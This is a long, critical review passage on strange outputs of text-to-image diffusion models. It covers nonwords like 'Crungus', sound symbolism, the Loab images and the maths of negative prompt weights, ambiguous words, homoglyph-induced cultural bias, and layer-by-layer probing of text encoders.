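If a nonword shares pieces with several real words, its embedding may lie somewhere between theirs. Whether such a point produces a sensible picture is a separate question, which Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested with real words. They drew 1,000 random pairs from a list of 1,000 common, easily pictured English nouns. For each pair they encoded "a photo of a" followed by the noun, and mixed the two results:

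mixed embedding = r × (embedding of A) + (1 − r) × (embedding of B)

Here r is the share of noun A, from 0.1 to 0.9. At r = 0.5, each of the 59,136 numbers is the average of the two originals, so a number that is 0.4 for "calf" and 0.8 for "cave" becomes 0.6. Whitaker's cross between a puppy and a skunk came from averaging token embeddings before the text encoder's transformer, whereas Matsuhira and colleagues averaged the transformer's output.

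Stable Diffusion 1.4 then made ten pictures from each mixture. To decide whether a noun was present in a picture, the researchers used CLIP to score how well the two matched. They set the threshold at 0.15, which best separated pictures paired with their own prompts from pictures paired with unrelated prompts. A pair counted as blended if at least two of its ten pictures contained both nouns.

By this criterion, 62% of the 116 pairs at the midpoint showed a blend, though a pair could qualify even if eight of its ten pictures showed only one noun, or neither. Under a looser criterion, which required each noun to appear in at least two pictures but not necessarily the same ones, 86% qualified. Some blends placed one thing with the other, such as a calf in a cave, while others merged their textures, as with an armoured spider.

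The classifier makes mistakes, but false detections probably do not explain the result. When noun A made up only a tenth of the mixture, the stricter criterion counted just 14% of pairs as blends. The share rose to a peak at the midpoint, then fell.

The same researchers also tried 242 nonwords, and between 55% and 71% of them gave blends of their two nearest nouns. This is limited evidence about "Crungus", because Matsuhira and colleagues had replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with one trained to place a nonword near words that sound like it, so that "broin" lands near "brain" and "bone". They also kept only nonwords that lay roughly midway between two nouns. The version with the highest score made very abstract pictures, which the classifier can easily misread. The experiments establish that points between words often have recognisable pictures, but not that an ordinary nonword typed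 into an unmodified model lands at such a point.

### Sharp letters and round letters

Psychologists have long known that some nonwords evoke shapes. When people are shown a jagged figure and a curved one and asked which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", the great majority call the jagged one "kiki". Linguists call this kind of link between sound and meaning sound symbolism. It is useful for testing text-to-image models because researchers can predict which nonwords should produce which pictures.

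Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, made up 648 three-syllable nonwords. Half used letters that people associate with sharpness, such as *k*, *t* and *i*, as in "kitaki". The other half used letters associated with roundness, such as *b*, *m* and *o*, as in "bodubo". They gave Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object".

To score the pictures, the researchers took ten adjectives for sharpness, such as "spiky", and ten for roundness, such as "plump". They summed the CLIP embeddings of each group and subtracted the round sum from the sharp sum, which gave a direction from round to sharp. A picture's score is how far its embedding extends along that direction. When one sharp-lettered and one round-lettered nonword are picked at random, the sharp-lettered one has the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was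 77% when the researchers scored the nonwords' CLIP text embeddings without generating any pictures.

CLIP both supplied the scores and served as the generator's text encoder, so a test with people is an important check. Participants saw two pictures and two nonwords and had to match them. They were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", and 55% of the time for random pairs from the larger set, which is only slightly better than guessing. A statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and between questions gave higher underlying success rates of 89% and 78%, but the raw figures better describe how easily a viewer could guess a word from its picture. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also checked whether the models had simply learned about the famous kiki-bouba experiment. They found little about it in the training data, and Stable Diffusion could not draw it coherently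 on request.

Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, tested the other direction, from figures to words, and got more mixed results. They showed 17 jagged and 17 curved figures to four models, none of them in use as an image generator, and measured which made-up labels each model favoured. When they looked only at the best single syllable for each figure, CLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the human pattern, but ViLT and BLIP2 did not. When they used the probabilities of all the syllables from CLIP, ViLT and BLIP2, the effect disappeared. For two-syllable words, GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, almost equally often for jagged and curved figures.

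The two studies are compatible. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that certain sounds in English tend to go with certain meanings, and that a model can learn this pattern from text without relating either to a visible shape. If so, the effect should be stronger in tests that start from text, as image generation does. Neither study shows that a model has learned anything about sound, since the models received only letters.

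### Two hundred new Crunguses

In the second study of *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) searched for more words like "Crungus", which produce a recognisable creature rather than just a general tendency toward sharp or round shapes. The search was based on the idea that some sound clusters carry associations in English, such as *cr-* in "crash" and "crush" or *sn-* in "snout" and "sniff". Fraser combined ten openings, ten middles and eight endings into 200 nonwords of five to nine letters.

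The three comparison groups were 100 random but pronounceable strings such as "diwoz", 50 unpronounceable consonant strings such as "nkblq", and four words that Fraser expected to work ("crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom"). Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 16 pictures for each prompt, using the same 16 seeds every time, for a total of 5,664.

The measure of consistency is called Purity@1. For every picture, a program finds the most similar other picture in the whole collection, judging similarity by CLIP embeddings. Then

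consistency of a word = pictures whose closest match comes from the same word / 16

If 6 of a word's 16 pictures are closest to another picture of the same word, the word scores 6/16, or 0.375. Chance would give about 0.003, because only 15 of the 5,663 possible matches belong to the same word. A high score also requires a word's pictures to differ from those of other words. If two nonwords both reliably produced the same goblin, their pictures would often be closest to pictures of the other word, and both words would score poorly.

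| Group | Words | Mean consistency | Median | Fully consistent | Left after Fraser's filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-symbolic nonwords | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 | 3 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 | 0 |
| Unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0.000 | 1 | Not filtered; treated as an anomaly |
| Words expected to work | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 | Not applicable |

The gap between 0.371 and 0.209 is about half the typical spread within the groups, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores of pronounceable and unpronounceable random strings did not differ reliably. Even the consonant strings scored far above 0.003 on average, although at least half of them scored zero. That supports Bach's point that a random string will sometimes produce consistent pictures. "Crungus" did not reach full consistency in this model, and "mushroom" was the only one of the four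 expected words that did.

Full consistency was rare in every group, at 3.5% of the sound-symbolic nonwords and 2% of each kind of random string. These numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Fraser then checked the fully consistent strings for real-world meanings and removed four of the seven. "Drudgea" recalled the Drudge Report, a news site, "skogum" contains the Swedish word for forest, and "crashor" and "groomus" contain "crash" and "groom". Of the remaining three, "snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" produced dune buggies, and "broomix" produced characters in the style of the Asterix comics.

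Fraser did not apply this filter evenly. "Crashax" contains "crash" just as "crashor" does, and "broomix" contains "broom". The rule that removed "groomus" would leave only "snudgeoid", one nonword out of 200. The unpronounceable string "wtxmtb" also reached full consistency, which Fraser attributed to a quirk of the tokenizer.

The same problem could affect the averages, because the filter covered only the perfect scores. By a rough count, a quarter of the hundred possible pairings of opening and middle spell an English word, such as "skunk", "sloth" or "broom", so the sound-symbolic group may have done better partly because it contained more real words. Fraser's breakdown by opening suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The *sl-* pairings spell words most often, yet nonwords with that opening averaged only 0.324. Those with *cr-* had the highest average, 0.473, although "crash"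 is nearly the only common word among their pairings. Recalculating the means without the nonwords that contain a real word would show how much of the difference those words explain.

The endings with the highest averages were *-ling*, *-us* and *-oid*. All three are common in names for creatures and organisms, and "Crungus" ends in *-us*. This fits Millière's idea that the look of a word can evoke a category, at least in the one model Fraser tested.

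### What survives of the hidden vocabulary

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds even for Hilton, who was trying to refute the claim that the model had a secret language, and later experiments suggest that such behaviour is ordinary. The best explanation is that the encoder had learned associations for pieces and shapes of words, and applied them to a string nobody had written before. The evidence for "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" is much weaker, because only half the pictures showed bugs and adding one word to the prompt produced pictures of grandmothers.

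The claim that the nonsense text in DALL-E 2's pictures belongs to the model's own vocabulary has almost no support beyond the original examples. A fair test would transcribe the text from several pictures of each topic on a long list, then use every transcription as a prompt, including the unpromising ones. Judges who did not know which topic each new picture came from would try to match the pictures to the topics. Daras and Dimakis showed only that a few strings, chosen after much trial and error, seemed to produce relevant pictures.

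## Loab and prompts with negative weights, autumn 2022

The next recurring figure to become famous after "Crungus" was Loab, an older woman with long dark hair and triangles of inflamed skin on her cheeks. Steph Maj Swanson, an artist who posts as Supercomposite, first came across the face in April 2022 while asking an image generator for the opposite of various prompts. Swanson named it Loab and published a Twitter thread about it on 6 September. The thread did not name the generator, so Loab was harder to check than "Crungus", which anyone could see by typing the word into DALL-E mini.

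### Two text prompts, then months of mixing pictures

Swanson's first prompt was "Brando::-1". The number after the colons is the weight of the text before it, and Swanson understood a weight of −1 as a request for a picture as unlike Marlon Brando as possible. The result looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" to see whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando again, but got the woman instead. Waite (2022) reports in *Loab*, an article based on an interview with Swanson, that this prompt produced four pictures of her against different backgrounds, most of them fairly normal-looking. One looked like an album cover, and her name came from the title on it.

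The gore appeared later, when Swanson prompted the model with pictures instead of words. Swanson combined a picture of Loab with one that a friend had generated, of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels in the style of Wes Anderson, and the model returned scenes of mutilation. Swanson then combined the results with other pictures and with one another, sometimes three or four at a time, and by September had at least a thousand images. Loab was recognisable in many of them, including one as a bee and one as the video-game character Kirby.

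There are two things to explain. The first is why negating a description of a logo led to this face, for which the evidence is two prompts and a handful of pictures. The second is why the face persisted and turned gory in later pictures. Negative weights have no obvious role there, because Swanson made those pictures using the face itself as an input.

### What a weight of −1 does

Guidance normally exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the denoiser's prediction. If the weight w is −1, it reverses the difference:

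guided prediction = e(x, no prompt) − [e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)] = 2e(x, no prompt) − e(x, prompt)

In the earlier example the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The guided prediction is now 0.10, as far below the unprompted value as the prompted one was above it.

To see which pictures this favours, write p(x) for the probability of a picture x among pictures in general, and p(x | prompt) for its probability among pictures with that caption. Apart from a scaling factor, an accurate noise prediction is the direction in which the logarithm of the probability falls fastest, so removing the noise moves the picture toward higher probability. Combining two predictions therefore combines two logarithms, and the sampler moves toward pictures with a high value of

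2 log p(x) − log p(x | prompt) = log [p(x)² / p(x | prompt)]

By Bayes' rule, p(x | prompt) equals p(x) × p(prompt | x) / p(prompt). The last term is the same for every picture, so it makes no difference to the comparison, and what remains is

p(x)² / p(x | prompt) ∝ p(x) / p(prompt | x)

Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, derive the same ratio, which favours pictures that are common and unlikely to carry the caption. They point out that a rule favouring only pictures improbable under the prompt would not define a proper probability distribution. Such a rule would favour most blocks of random numbers, which are very improbable as pictures of Brando but are not pictures of anything else either.

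An invented model that knows four kinds of picture shows what the ratio does to "Brando":

| Kind of picture | Share of all pictures | Chance of the caption "Brando" | Share / chance | Share after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Logos | 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Other people's faces | 25% | 1 in 4,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Brando | 5% | 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

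Brando almost never appears, and the model may instead produce a landscape, a logo or somebody else's face, depending on the starting noise. The shares are also sensitive to tiny changes in the model's probabilities. If the model put the chance that a logo has the caption "Brando" at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, logos would make up 77% of the results. Training pictures give a network very little information about such small chances, so its errors there can determine which pictures appear as the "opposite".

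The second prompt works the same way. Negating "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" makes logos and skylines unlikely and leaves almost everything else, of which portraits of Brando are a very small part. Swanson gave much the same account in an interview with Distractify. *She Looks Like a Nice Computer-Generated Lady Having Some Rough Times* (Tisdale, 2022) reports that Swanson did not find it strange to end up with a face, because so many images contain one. This is consistent with the formula, but the formula does not explain why all four pictures showed the same woman, at least if the tool started each of them from different noise.

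All this assumes that the tool used guidance in the standard way, and nobody outside knows whether it did. It may have multiplied the −1 by a built-in guidance strength. At 7.5, that would turn the prediction of 0.10 into 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.10 = −0.55, a much stronger push. The tool may also have worked differently. In The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, Swanson recalls starting out in 2021 with Deep Daze and VQGAN+CLIP. Those programs repeatedly adjust a picture to improve its CLIP match with the prompt. A negative weight would make them worsen the match, which is closer to a literal search for the least similar picture.

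### Negating twice in an open model

Desai and Vasconcelos ran an experiment very similar to Swanson's on Stable Diffusion. They left the main prompt empty and entered the text they wanted to negate as a negative prompt. For "woman in black dress on the red carpet wearing a ring on the finger", one result was a house with a garden. Most of the images made no sense to people as opposites of the prompts, and a few were patterns hard to describe.

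For the second step, they wrote a caption for each negative picture and negated it, again with an empty main prompt. In the examples they show, the resulting pictures fitted the original text. It was therefore reasonable for Swanson to expect that the opposite of the logo might be Brando, even though the attempt failed. However, the examples are few, and Desai and Vasconcelos deliberately chose prompts that Stable Diffusion handles well. Their captions were also ordinary descriptions, while half of Swanson's caption was gibberish lettering.

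Desai and Vasconcelos found better evidence that these strange opposites have some meaning within the model. They generated pictures from the original prompt with and without the negative picture's caption as a negative prompt. For prompts that named two animals or objects, people judged the picture made with the caption more faithful to the prompt in 64% of comparisons and the one made without it in 19%, with no clear winner in the rest. The captions also did better than random negative prompts, so the gain did not come merely from having a negative prompt.

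(Readers who want to try this should watch the settings. Most current programs put the negative text where the empty text would normally go. With an empty main prompt and the usual guidance of 7.5, the prediction becomes 7.5e(x, no prompt) − 6.5e(x, prompt), which is a weight of −6.5 and not −1.)

### When negative prompts misfire

Most people add a negative prompt to a main prompt to keep something out of the picture. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied how this works in Stable Diffusion 2, using ten pairs of prompts, ten seeds and 30 denoising steps. They tracked cross-attention scores, which indicate where each word influences the picture.

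Words took effect later in the negative prompt than in the main prompt. When "glasses" was in the main prompt, its attention fell on the woman's head within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth. The sampler combines the two predictions only by subtracting one from the other, so the negative word has no face to act on until the main prompt has produced one. Across the prompt pairs, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off around step 10. Negative prompts removed objects by cancelling them, which failed if it started too late. In one successful case, attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, it reached the right corner only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete.

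Ban and colleagues also found an effect they call reverse activation. In one example, the model drew a person without glasses when it had no negative prompt. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps, the finished picture had glasses. Their explanation is that against a blank background, subtracting an object's pattern leaves an outline of it, just as adding the pattern would. The denoiser then develops the outline into the object, which stays because the denoiser's predictions change little from one step to the next. One of the four Loab pictures was an album cover with a title on it, which is odd because the prompt negated a logo with lettering. Reverse activation could explain the title, but not the woman.

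*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) proposes accumulating negative prompts during generation to push a model away from conventional versions of a subject and toward unusual ones. This supports one of Swanson's lessons, that negative weights are a good way to find accidents.

They are less good at leaving things out, and even in 2026 negating a word is a poor guide to what the picture will contain. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2026) used OpenAI's language model o3 to generate 200 difficult pairs of prompts in which the unwanted thing is typically an essential part of the wanted one, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Ordinary guidance with a negative prompt scored 0.300 for avoiding the unwanted part. Their own method reverses the sign of the negative words' values inside the attention layers, so that each patch of the picture cancels a negative word in proportion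 to how much the patch attends to that word. It scored 0.420, or 0.545 at a stronger setting that reduced picture quality somewhat. When Guo and Du asked for an abstract painting of a car and negated "car", they got half-cancelled cars.

### Strong guidance and the edge of the data

The four women might look alike because guidance pushed the images so strongly. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance does not sample from the distribution that its formula suggests. The ratio derived above is exact only for finished pictures, but the sampler works with noisy ones during generation. The correct method would reweight the pictures before adding noise. Guidance reweights them after noise is added, which gives a different result.

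Their simplest example has two classes of data on a line, one spread between −2 and −1 and the other between 1 and 2. Stronger guidance toward the right-hand class makes the samples pile up near 2, the end farthest from the other class, even though every point from 1 to 2 belongs to the right-hand class with certainty and none fits the label better than any other. The samples overshoot 2 before coming back. Chidambaram and colleagues also constructed cases with a small error in the network's predictions beyond the end of the data. However small the error, strong enough guidance left the samples outside the data.

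If something similar happens with pictures, a strong push would give less variety, more extreme examples and eventually distortion. That would fit Loab very well. But the theorems concern a push toward a class, and Swanson's prompts pushed away from one without specifying a target. Later work has also narrowed the result. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Pavasovic and colleagues found that the crowding at the edge vanishes in high dimensions for a mixture of two bell curves. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses many classes in many dimensions and finds crowding only for what it calls surface classes. With two classes on a line, both are surface classes, so the simple example could not have revealed the difference. Applying any of this to a negated logo in an unknown model is a guess.

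### Pushing away from Marilyn Monroe

Fraser tested negative prompts on faces in the first study of the paper that also contains the 200 nonwords. The model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the face to avoid was Marilyn Monroe's. Each of the three arms used seeds 1 to 10. In arm A, the main prompt described Monroe's opposite, including jet black slicked hair, harsh lighting and "skeletal features". In arm B, the main prompt described an ordinary studio portrait of a woman, and the negative prompt listed Monroe's features, such as "platinum blonde" and "beauty mark". Arm C combined the description of Monroe's opposite with the negative prompt.

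Fraser then repeated all three arms with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model without retraining it. This LoRA made the model's images look more like Monroe. Fraser had trained it on 52 pictures that the model generated from descriptions of her features, without her name or any photograph, and had picked the best likenesses over four rounds.

Fraser measured how closely the faces in an arm resembled one another using ArcFace, a face-recognition network that gives similar embeddings to photographs of the same person. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean the faces are unrelated.

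| Arm | Main prompt | Negative prompt | Faces detected | Average similarity | With the LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monroe's opposite | Standard quality terms | 9 of 10 | 0.245 | 0.465 |
| B | Ordinary portrait | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.071 | 0.181 |
| C | Monroe's opposite | Monroe's features | 7 of 10 | 0.287 | 0.331 |

Arm B is the one to compare with Loab, and its faces had almost nothing in common. Even the most similar pair scored only 0.149. Avoiding Monroe did not lead to any particular other woman, which is what the ratio p(x)/p(prompt | x) would suggest. (The comparison is loose, since arm B had a main prompt and Swanson's did not.)

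Fraser makes more of arm C, which produced distorted, monstrous faces with bone-like features, while arm A stayed within normal portraiture. With the LoRA, the faces in arm C became anatomically plausible but still unsettling. Fraser concludes that pushing and pulling together drive the model past its usual faces into sparse regions of the latent space. A simpler explanation may be that arm C's faces were distorted partly because its negative prompt lacked the standard quality terms people use to prevent deformities. Arm A's negative prompt included these terms, but the list that Fraser prints for Monroe's features does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because arm B apparently lacked the terms too and Fraser does not describe its faces as monstrous. But arm C's main prompt also specified sunken eyes and skeletal features. The similarity scores don't help much either, since the difference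 between 0.245 and 0.287 is based on 36 pairs of faces in one arm and 21 in the other.

Two further observations bear on the idea that a face can have its own place in latent space. In early rounds of training, an unintended face kept appearing that had some of the requested features but was not Monroe. This is the closest thing to Loab in Fraser's study, though Fraser did not measure how often it appeared. Fraser also raised the strength of the LoRA from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with three seeds, and saw faces switch abruptly between 0.5 and 0.75. Fraser takes this as evidence that identities have sharp boundaries, but a steep, gradual change would have looked the same because Fraser tested no settings between those two.

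### An island in the latent space

Swanson called Loab "an emergent island in the latent space" that nobody knew how to reach with words. The idea is that a model can represent far more pictures than anyone can describe, and that some places in its latent space may be as well defined as a celebrity's face even though no one has described them. A picture can locate such a place when words can't. If Loab has one, the model should reproduce her accurately from her picture, keep her recognisable when she is mixed with other things, and return to her readily.

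In PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, the artist Swanson says that pictures of most celebrities become more distorted when used as image prompts, whereas Loab "pretty much stays the same" over several generations. Swanson also reported that the pattern seemed to hold for several models, perhaps because they all used CLIP in some way or because of a quirk in the training data. Swanson supposed that the gore appeared because Loab's region of the latent space lay next to violent imagery and was isolated enough that a mixture had little else to draw on.

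None of this is absurd, since Whitaker's cross between a puppy and a skunk came from a point that no typed word corresponds to, and Matsuhira and colleagues found that many such points produce recognisable pictures. The comparison with celebrities is weaker than it sounds, though. People know Brando's face well enough to notice when a copy is slightly off, but Loab has no original outside the pictures, so anyone with long dark hair and red cheeks will pass as her. A model also generated her picture in the first place, so at least one model can draw her. The fair comparison would be with other generated faces that depict no real person.

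Max Read, a journalist, objected in his newsletter the same week that if you keep asking a model to combine a picture of a creepy-looking woman with other pictures, it is unsurprising that bits of her persist. He also noticed that many of the most disturbing images in the thread do not look much like Loab. Viewers had to judge the likeness for themselves, and they differed even about basic features. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023), for example, describes the figure in the first picture Swanson posted as highly androgynous, with stubble.

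Swanson had an answer to this kind of objection. Loab sometimes vanished from a line of pictures and reappeared later, "out of nowhere". Mixing could still produce that. Suppose that the tool averages the embeddings of the pictures it receives. After three rounds of mixing with unrelated pictures, Loab makes up one eighth of the result, perhaps too little to see. Now cross that picture with one from a second line that also began with Loab but used different partners. Both contain one eighth of Loab, so their average does too, while the share of every other ingredient halves. The last partner in each line drops from a half to a quarter, and Loab has gained ground on all of them without anyone adding her back. A few more crosses of this kind could make her visible again. Her return would be hard to explain only in a line with no Loab among its ancestors, and Swanson's account does not describe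 one. (Copying a model's output back into it many times has other effects, which return with the chat assistants of 2025.)

The gore is harder to explain. Read suggests that if designers tune a model to make pleasant pictures, negative weights would tend to produce unpleasant ones. That might explain a sad face, but the sad faces were mild, and the horror began when Swanson used image prompts. A damaged-looking face next to children and dark corridors is a stock scene from horror films, and a model trained on such pictures could easily complete the scene with gore. This is close to Swanson's own explanation, but it doesn't require an island in the latent space. Swanson also chose which pictures to use as prompts for new ones, and an artist who finds one gory result interesting is likely to continue with it.

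Read also passes on a geometrical argument from Matthew Skala. In many shapes, the farthest point from any starting place is always one of a few points. In a square, for example, it is always one of the four corners. Different negative prompts might therefore keep leading to the same few pictures. This argument would fit a tool that searched for the least similar picture, but it fits standard guidance less well, because the guidance formula favours common pictures and has no term for distance. Skala himself says the argument does not explain why Loab in particular should be at a corner.

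### No model, no repeat

Swanson would not confirm or deny which model had produced Loab, according to Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, but said that Loab existed in several. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* explains that the artist did not want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with the same tools. That is a decent reason, but withholding the name made the claim impossible to check. In 2023 Pfefferkorn and Sunde wrote that Swanson had never revealed the program.

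In a Hugging Face forum post titled *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, a user called Blursed described entering the prompt in a Stable Diffusion demo, which ignored the "::-1" and drew the text. Another user replied that the notation belongs to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and that Swanson had used it in April. The second user gave no proof. The failure in the demo is not evidence against Swanson's account, because the demo did not support negative weights and Stable Diffusion was publicly released four months after the discovery.

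The claim that Loab exists in several models has some support, but only from image prompts. Swanson reported that a new version of Stable Diffusion by Justin Pinkney, which takes a picture as its prompt, recognised her very consistently. This shows that the model can copy a face it is given, which it might also do with any stranger's photograph. To show that a second model already represented Loab, someone would have to get that model to produce her from text alone.

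Swanson told The Mary Sue that the images in the main part of the story were "not touched up", and nothing suggests that the account is invented. A truthful account of a few striking results still leaves out most of what a test requires:

| Missing record | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the model | Whether anyone else can run the two prompts |
| Exact settings, including how the tool applied the −1 | Whether the derivation above applies, and how strong the push was |
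| Seeds, and whether the four pictures shared one | Whether the same woman appears from independent noise |
| All negative prompts tried before and after these two | How many attempts it took to find one recurring face |
| Parents and mixing shares of every later picture | Whether Loab ever returned in a line that did not begin with her |
| Rejected pictures as well as published ones | How often mixtures kept her face or turned gory |
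| The same mixtures made with other generated faces | Whether Loab persists more than an ordinary stranger would |

Anyone with a model that accepts image prompts could test the last row without secret information. They could take one of the published Loab pictures and twenty other generated portraits, mix each with the same set of harmless pictures, and have people who don't know the story count how many results show a recognisable face and how many show blood.

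## Tracing odd pictures to the text encoder and the training data, from 2022

Unlike Loab, other odd results from 2022 were easy to repeat. Several also occurred in Stable Diffusion, whose parts anyone can change one at a time. If a researcher changes only the text encoder's output and an oddity disappears, that output was at least part of the cause. Tracing an oddity to the training data requires different evidence, such as finding the training image that the model copied.

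### One word, two objects

DALL-E 2 often drew a word with two meanings as two things. When the prompt was "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", the picture usually showed both the animal and the wooden bat. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, wrote 17 prompts of this kind and generated 12 pictures from each. Both meanings appeared in 164 of the 204 pictures, or 80%. They chose the prompts to provoke the effect, so the figure does not measure how common it was in ordinary use.

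A word could also change the wrong object. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 pictures, and "a fish and an ingot" gave none. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property appeared on the wrong object in 97% of the test pictures and 15% of the controls. Some controls were weaker. To show that a zebra leads to a zebra crossing, Rassin and colleagues compared "a zebra and a street" with "a zebra and a gravel street". "A horse and a street" would have been a better control, because the gravel street keeps the zebra and rules out the crossing.

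One prompt suggests that the confusion involves meanings as well as spellings. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, although it does not contain the word "crane". "A bird and a construction site" did not produce both.

Rassin and colleagues could not inspect DALL-E 2 and left open whether its encoder or its image generator was responsible. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, studied this question in Stable Diffusion, where the effect is rarer. They suspected that the encoder's row of numbers for "bat" is a sum of the two meanings. A translation program with such a row still has to output one French word or the other, but a denoiser can put both meanings in the picture.

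To test this, they wrote sets of matching sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". By comparing the row for "bat" across these sentences, they estimated a direction for each meaning. In a new prompt, they removed the parts of that row that lay along either direction, then added the direction for one meaning, leaving all other rows unchanged. The pictures shifted toward the chosen meaning, for "bat" and for other words such as "bass", "crane" and "seal".

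The experiment shows that one row of the encoder's output can determine which meaning appears. It is weaker evidence that the original row was a sum of two meanings, because adding a strong "animal" direction might produce animals whatever the row contained before. White and Cotterell also report that rows from ambiguous sentences tended to overlap negatively with both directions, whereas a simple sum should overlap positively with both. Averaging the encodings of two nouns gave both objects in 41.5% of pictures, but they reported only pairs for which they had already seen averaging work. The random pairs that Matsuhira and colleagues tested later are better evidence that a denoiser can draw two things from one mixture.

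The theory correctly predicted the effect of editing the row, but it explains only in hindsight why smaller models draw both meanings less often. White and Cotterell suggest that a smaller model may have no room to represent an unlikely meaning, but Rassin and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion often failed to follow the prompt at all.

### A letter from another alphabet

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but that a computer stores differently, such as the Latin A, the Greek capital alpha and the Cyrillic A. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters with homoglyphs in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. With a Greek A at the start of "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like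 Athens. When a Korean character replaced the "o" in the word "of" in "A photo of an actress", the women in the pictures looked Korean.

They measured the effect by comparing pictures with a description that names the culture, such as "a small Greek town":

relative bias = (similarity with the foreign letter − similarity without it) / similarity without it

where a separate CLIP model supplies the similarities. If the letter raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.30, the relative bias is 50%.

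Struppek and colleagues had two good reasons to attribute the bias to the text encoder. First, they subtracted the embedding of Latin characters from that of Korean or Arabic ones and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. This changed the pictures in much the same way as putting a foreign letter in the prompt. They then retrained only Stable Diffusion's encoder, so that a prompt with any of five look-alike letters gave nearly the same embedding as the plain version. After 500 training steps the bias had almost disappeared, and picture quality had hardly changed, with an FID of 17.22 compared with 17.05 before.

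The association presumably comes from the training captions. Greek letters appear mostly in captions written by Greek speakers, who often post pictures of Greece. Struppek and colleagues did not search the captions to check this, but they compared CLIP with a version trained on about a hundred languages. They tested how closely each model associated characters from five scripts with words for the matching cultures. Ordinary CLIP showed a significant association for all five scripts, and the multilingual version showed a significant association for none. They generated no pictures with the multilingual encoder, so its result applies only to embeddings.

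If this explanation is right, a letter should have a clearer effect when only one culture uses it. The results mostly fit. An "o" with a dot below, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion, and nobody could have predicted which model would produce which.

### Pictures from halfway through the encoder

The edits described so far treat the encoder as a single step, but it consists of many layers. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a simple way to see what the earlier layers contain. They stop the encoder at some layer, rescale that layer's output in the way the encoder normally rescales its last, and pass the result to the unchanged denoiser:

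picture for layer k = denoiser(rescaled output of layer k)

They did this at every fourth layer of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses the language model T5. People and OpenAI's GPT-4V then answered roughly 66,500 questions about the pictures.

In Deep Floyd, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only between 20 and 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds of frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals appeared by about layer 8, while rare ones mostly appeared only in the top layers.

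The method is most useful when the final picture is wrong. In about 80% of the failures on simple prompts about coloured objects, or about one thing in or on another, an earlier layer had given a correct picture. The denoiser could evidently draw what the prompt described, so the later layers of the encoder must have lost or obscured something. In other failures, no layer gave a correct picture. For the prompt "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the model applies "black" to the bear because "black bear" is such a common phrase. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the picture.

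A bad picture from an early layer is harder to interpret. The denoiser was trained with only the encoder's final output, so an early layer might represent the green bear in a form the denoiser cannot use.

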